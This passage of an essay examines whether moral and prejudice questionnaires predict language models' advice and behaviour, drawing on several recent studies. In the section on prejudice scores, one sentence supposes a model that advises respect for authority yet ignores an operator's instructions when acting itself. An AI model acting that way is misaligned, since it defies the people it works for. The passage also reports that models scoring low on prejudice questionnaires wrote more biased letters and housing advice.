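The more demanding test was of *ecological validity*, which here means whether the scores match what models do in realistic tasks. For the MFQ, models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's underperformance to a manager. The dilemmas about care, fairness and loyalty came from the existing DailyDilemmas collection, and those about authority and purity came from Reddit advice forums. Each dilemma involved an action that either upheld or violated one foundation. GPT-4o classified the advice as favoring that action, opposing it or ambiguous. A model's score on a foundation was the share of dilemmas in which its advice upheld that foundation.

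Across sixteen models, the correlations between MFQ scores and the advice the models gave were negative or weakly positive for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. If the MFQ measured a general concern that also guides advice, models with higher care scores should have given more caring advice, and likewise for the other foundations. Centaur was excluded because it did not follow the instructions well enough.

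Random variation in the advice is not a good explanation for this result. Jung and colleagues publish each model's average score and its standard deviation over five runs, from which it is possible to estimate how much of the variation between models is real:

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Advice upholding the foundation, lowest to highest model | Reliability over repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | 44% to 64% | 0.89 |
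| Fairness | 43 | 59% to 71% | 0.75 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 32% to 46% | 0.75 |
| Authority | 60 | 23% to 34% | 0.85 |
| Purity | 44 | 39% to 57% | 0.81 |

The last column gives the share of the observed variance between models that remains after subtracting the noise variance expected in an average of five runs. Even the lowest value, 0.75, would allow a correlation of up to $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87, with a perfectly measured trait. But these estimates cover only repeats of the same dilemmas, and a different selection of dilemmas could change the ranking of the models. On fairness, the highest and lowest models are only about five dilemmas apart.

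The small sample of 16 models is a bigger limitation. The 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.50 for a measured correlation of zero, and from about −0.33 to 0.63 for a measured correlation of 0.2. The true uncertainty is larger because several models belong to the same family. The data are therefore strong evidence against a close match between MFQ scores and advice, but they can't rule out a modest positive relation of a size psychologists often find useful in people.

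### What the advice scores count

The scoring may also have hidden part of a relation between questionnaire scores and behaviour. It counted ambiguous advice as upholding none of the five foundations, so a model that set out both sides and left the decision to the user would score low on all of them, whatever its priorities. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, scored lowest on care, authority and purity and close to lowest on the other two. It may give little weight to any of the five, but it is at least as likely that its advice was often ambiguous. Reporting the share of ambiguous answers and recalculating the scores without them would help to distinguish between these explanations.

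Two of the researchers checked 100 pieces of advice by hand. They disagreed with each other on only two, and their final labels matched GPT-4o's on 88%. If the judge's errors were random and equally common in both directions, a true score $s$ would become

$$0.88s + 0.12(1-s) = 0.12 + 0.76s$$

so differences between models would shrink by about a quarter. This alone would leave the correlations unchanged, because every score would shrink toward 50% in the same way. But the errors came mostly from long answers, and some models write longer answers than others. Such errors could change the order of the models.

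A deeper problem is that the MFQ asks how much each concern matters, while a dilemma asks which concern should win. Suppose two models give these scores and then advise someone whose colleague is underperforming:

| Model | Loyalty score | Fairness score | Likely advice if the stronger concern wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 5 | Report the colleague |
| Second | 3 | 2 | Don't report the colleague |

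The first model scores higher on loyalty but gives less loyal advice, even though both models act exactly as their scores imply. It would be fairer to predict each piece of advice from the difference between a model's scores on the two conflicting foundations. This would require labelling both sides of every dilemma, whereas Jung and colleagues scored each dilemma for a single foundation.

### Prejudice scores that point the wrong way

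This explanation does not work for the prejudice scales. To test for sexism, the researchers had models write reference letters for 24 male and 24 female candidates, then counted stereotyped words, such as those describing men as able and women as caring. To test for racism, they had models recommend neighborhoods to white and Black users who were otherwise identical. In both tasks, models with more biased output tended to have lower prejudice scores on the questionnaires, with moderate to strong negative correlations. Using the questionnaires to choose the least prejudiced model could therefore lead someone to pick one of the most biased.

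Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. Model size could also contribute to the negative correlation. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the score for racial bias in housing advice rose steadily with size, from 0.86 to 3.21, and the small Gemma 3 1B scored almost zero. A larger model may be better both at recognizing a racist questionnaire item and at using a user's race to guess which neighborhood to recommend. Comparing models of similar size would show whether the correlation remains.

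Moral questionnaires may trigger the same kind of trained response less often, since few people find it offensive to be asked whether compassion is important. The prejudice results are therefore more a reason for caution about the MFQ than direct evidence against it. Jung and colleagues tested only one task for each questionnaire, and giving advice is only one kind of behaviour. A model might advise users to respect authority and still ignore an operator's instructions when carrying out a task itself.

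### The charge of moral hypocrisy

An earlier paper, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), compared what models endorse in the MFQ with how they judge the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which are short descriptions of wrongdoing. The study used 68 vignettes, each describing an act meant to violate a single foundation. The fairness vignettes include a student copying a classmate's answers in a final exam and an athlete taking a shortcut to win a marathon. Respondents rate how wrong each act is on a five-point scale.

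Nunes and colleagues distinguish two kinds of conflict. A model is *inconsistent* if it gives conflicting answers at the same level of abstraction, for example by rating unequal treatment as highly relevant and unfairness as irrelevant. It is *hypocritical* if its abstract answers conflict with its concrete ones, for example by rating fairness as highly relevant but finding nothing wrong in the case of the student or the athlete.

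Nunes and colleagues planned to test four models, but Gemini Pro and Llama 2 gave no valid results, which left GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long since replaced. They found that each model was reasonably consistent within each questionnaire, compared with people, but that its answers to the two questionnaires contradicted each other. Jung and colleagues summarize this study as having found reasonable validity and low reliability, which is nearly the opposite of what it concluded.

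The word "hypocrisy" implies more than such data can show, because a hypocrite ordinarily pretends to hold a value. Nunes and colleagues recognize that their definition is broad, and argue that declaring a value and contradicting it is enough, since researchers can only observe a model's text. But their results would look the same if a model had no settled values and responded differently to two kinds of question. The vignettes are also a questionnaire. Rating a stranger's cheating as wrong is more concrete than rating the importance of fairness, but it is still a judgment rather than an action.

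Nunes and colleagues use an analysis designed for human samples, which tests whether people who care more about fairness also judge cheating more harshly. Two models are too few to show such a relation, and repeated runs of one model can't stand in for different respondents. The models' average answers are also hard to compare across the two questionnaires, because one has the models rate relevance and the other wrongness. The study is good evidence that these two models' MFQ scores did not carry over to another test, but weak evidence about why.

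### Scores in different languages

Translation is another change of form, and the results look contradictory on how much a model's values depend on the language of the question. In a December 2024 study, models' scores on the MFQ-2 varied between languages. In a January 2026 study, models' value profiles in English and Chinese correlated at 0.954 or more.

Both can be true, because a correlation between profiles ignores the level of the scores. Here is an invented example:

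| Foundation | English | Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.6 | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| Fairness | 4.2 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Loyalty | 3.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| Authority | 3.2 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Purity | 2.5 | 2.3 | −0.2 |

Every score is lower in Chinese, and care falls by 0.7 points, which a researcher comparing scores one at a time would call a clear effect of language. Yet the two profiles correlate at 0.999 because the foundations keep almost the same relative positions. The average squared difference between two profiles splits exactly into three parts:

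$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2 = (\bar x - \bar y)^2 + (s_x - s_y)^2 + 2 s_x s_y (1 - r)$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average scores in the two languages, $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations within each profile (dividing by $k$, the number of scores), and $r$ is their correlation. In the example, the parts are 0.176 for the difference in level, 0.037 for spread and 0.001 for shape, so the correlation captures less than 1% of the total difference.

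The instruments could also matter, because a broad set of values usually includes some that nearly every model rates highly, such as kindness to others, and some that nearly every model rates low, such as power over others. This contrast alone raises correlations. A correlation of 0.954 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strongly the profiles of two different models correlate in the same language. If that correlation is also about 0.95, changing the language alters a profile roughly as much as changing the model.

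The two studies also tested models from different periods, and English and Chinese are better represented in training text than most languages. To find out why the results conflict, a researcher could give the same models both questionnaires in the same languages and report all three parts of the difference, repeating the runs in each language to measure random variation as a baseline. Until then, anyone who claims that moral scores are stable across languages should specify whether they mean the scores themselves or only their order.

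### When a gap between endorsement and conduct is ordinary

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that people don't always act on what they endorse either. Research cited by Oliver, Crawley and colleagues in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* indicates that abstract and concrete questions can bring out different concerns in the same person. In one experiment in Britain and the United States, people from opposite ends of the political spectrum ranked concrete violations in much the same order, but agreed far less when they ranked MFQ items. A mismatch between the MFQ and concrete judgments therefore doesn't prove that a respondent has no moral concerns, since many people show one.

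Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that earlier personality-test studies that found a gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour don't show whether models lack coherence or whether the test conditions made coherence impossible to detect. Those studies used broad traits, which predict specific behaviour only weakly even in people. They also put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations and did little to match the contexts.

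Much of this applies to the study by Jung and colleagues. The MFQ asks about loyalty in general, with items on countries, groups and families, while the dilemmas may concern a friend or a colleague. The obvious remedies have drawbacks. A questionnaire item about how important it is to keep a promise to help a relative move house would probably predict the verdict on Dana, but the two questions would be so similar that this would be little more than another test of rewording. Putting the questionnaire and the dilemmas in one conversation could raise the correlation just because the model's earlier answer would be in its context. A convincing result would need separate conversations and situations that the questionnaire does not describe.

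In 2026, *Knowing But Not Doing* compared the values that models state with the actions they choose, and its title refers to the gap between them. Another 2026 project gave 25 language models a questionnaire written specifically for them. This deals with the objection that some MFQ items assume a human respondent, but researchers still need to compare the answers with behaviour, and 25 models are few for that purpose. Even if the models were unrelated to one another, a correlation of 0.5 between questionnaire scores and behaviour would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.75.

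The defence needs a study in which people and models take the same questionnaire and face the same dilemmas. Jung and colleagues gave their human participants the questionnaires but not the advice task. They write that human test scores, unlike the models', are linked to behaviour, but the studies they cite for this concern sexism and racism. For the MFQ, Nunes and colleagues cite research in which people's scores predicted their answers to sacrificial dilemmas and their ratings of vignettes. That is evidence of coherent judgment, but it doesn't show how people behave. These data don't show whether 144 people's MFQ scores would have predicted their advice any better than the models' scores did.

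Such a comparison would also have to allow for how little the models differ. Correlations are lower in a group whose members are similar, even if the underlying relation is the same. If MFQ scores correlated at 0.3 with advice among models, and people's scores were spread twice as widely, the same relation would produce a correlation of about 0.53 among people:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{1 - 0.3^2 + (2 \times 0.3)^2}} \approx 0.53$$

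Researchers should compare both the correlations and how much the advice changes for each additional point on the questionnaire. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with reasonable confidence takes about 85 independent respondents, who are easy to find among people but hard to find among models.

Showing that people also have a gap between what they endorse and what they do would not make questionnaires much more useful for studying models, because a correlation of 0.3 leaves 91% of the variation in advice unexplained. Psychologists accept weak predictors partly because they can't watch thousands of people make hundreds of decisions. But a researcher who wants to know whether a language model's advice is loyal can ask it about several hundred dilemmas in an afternoon.
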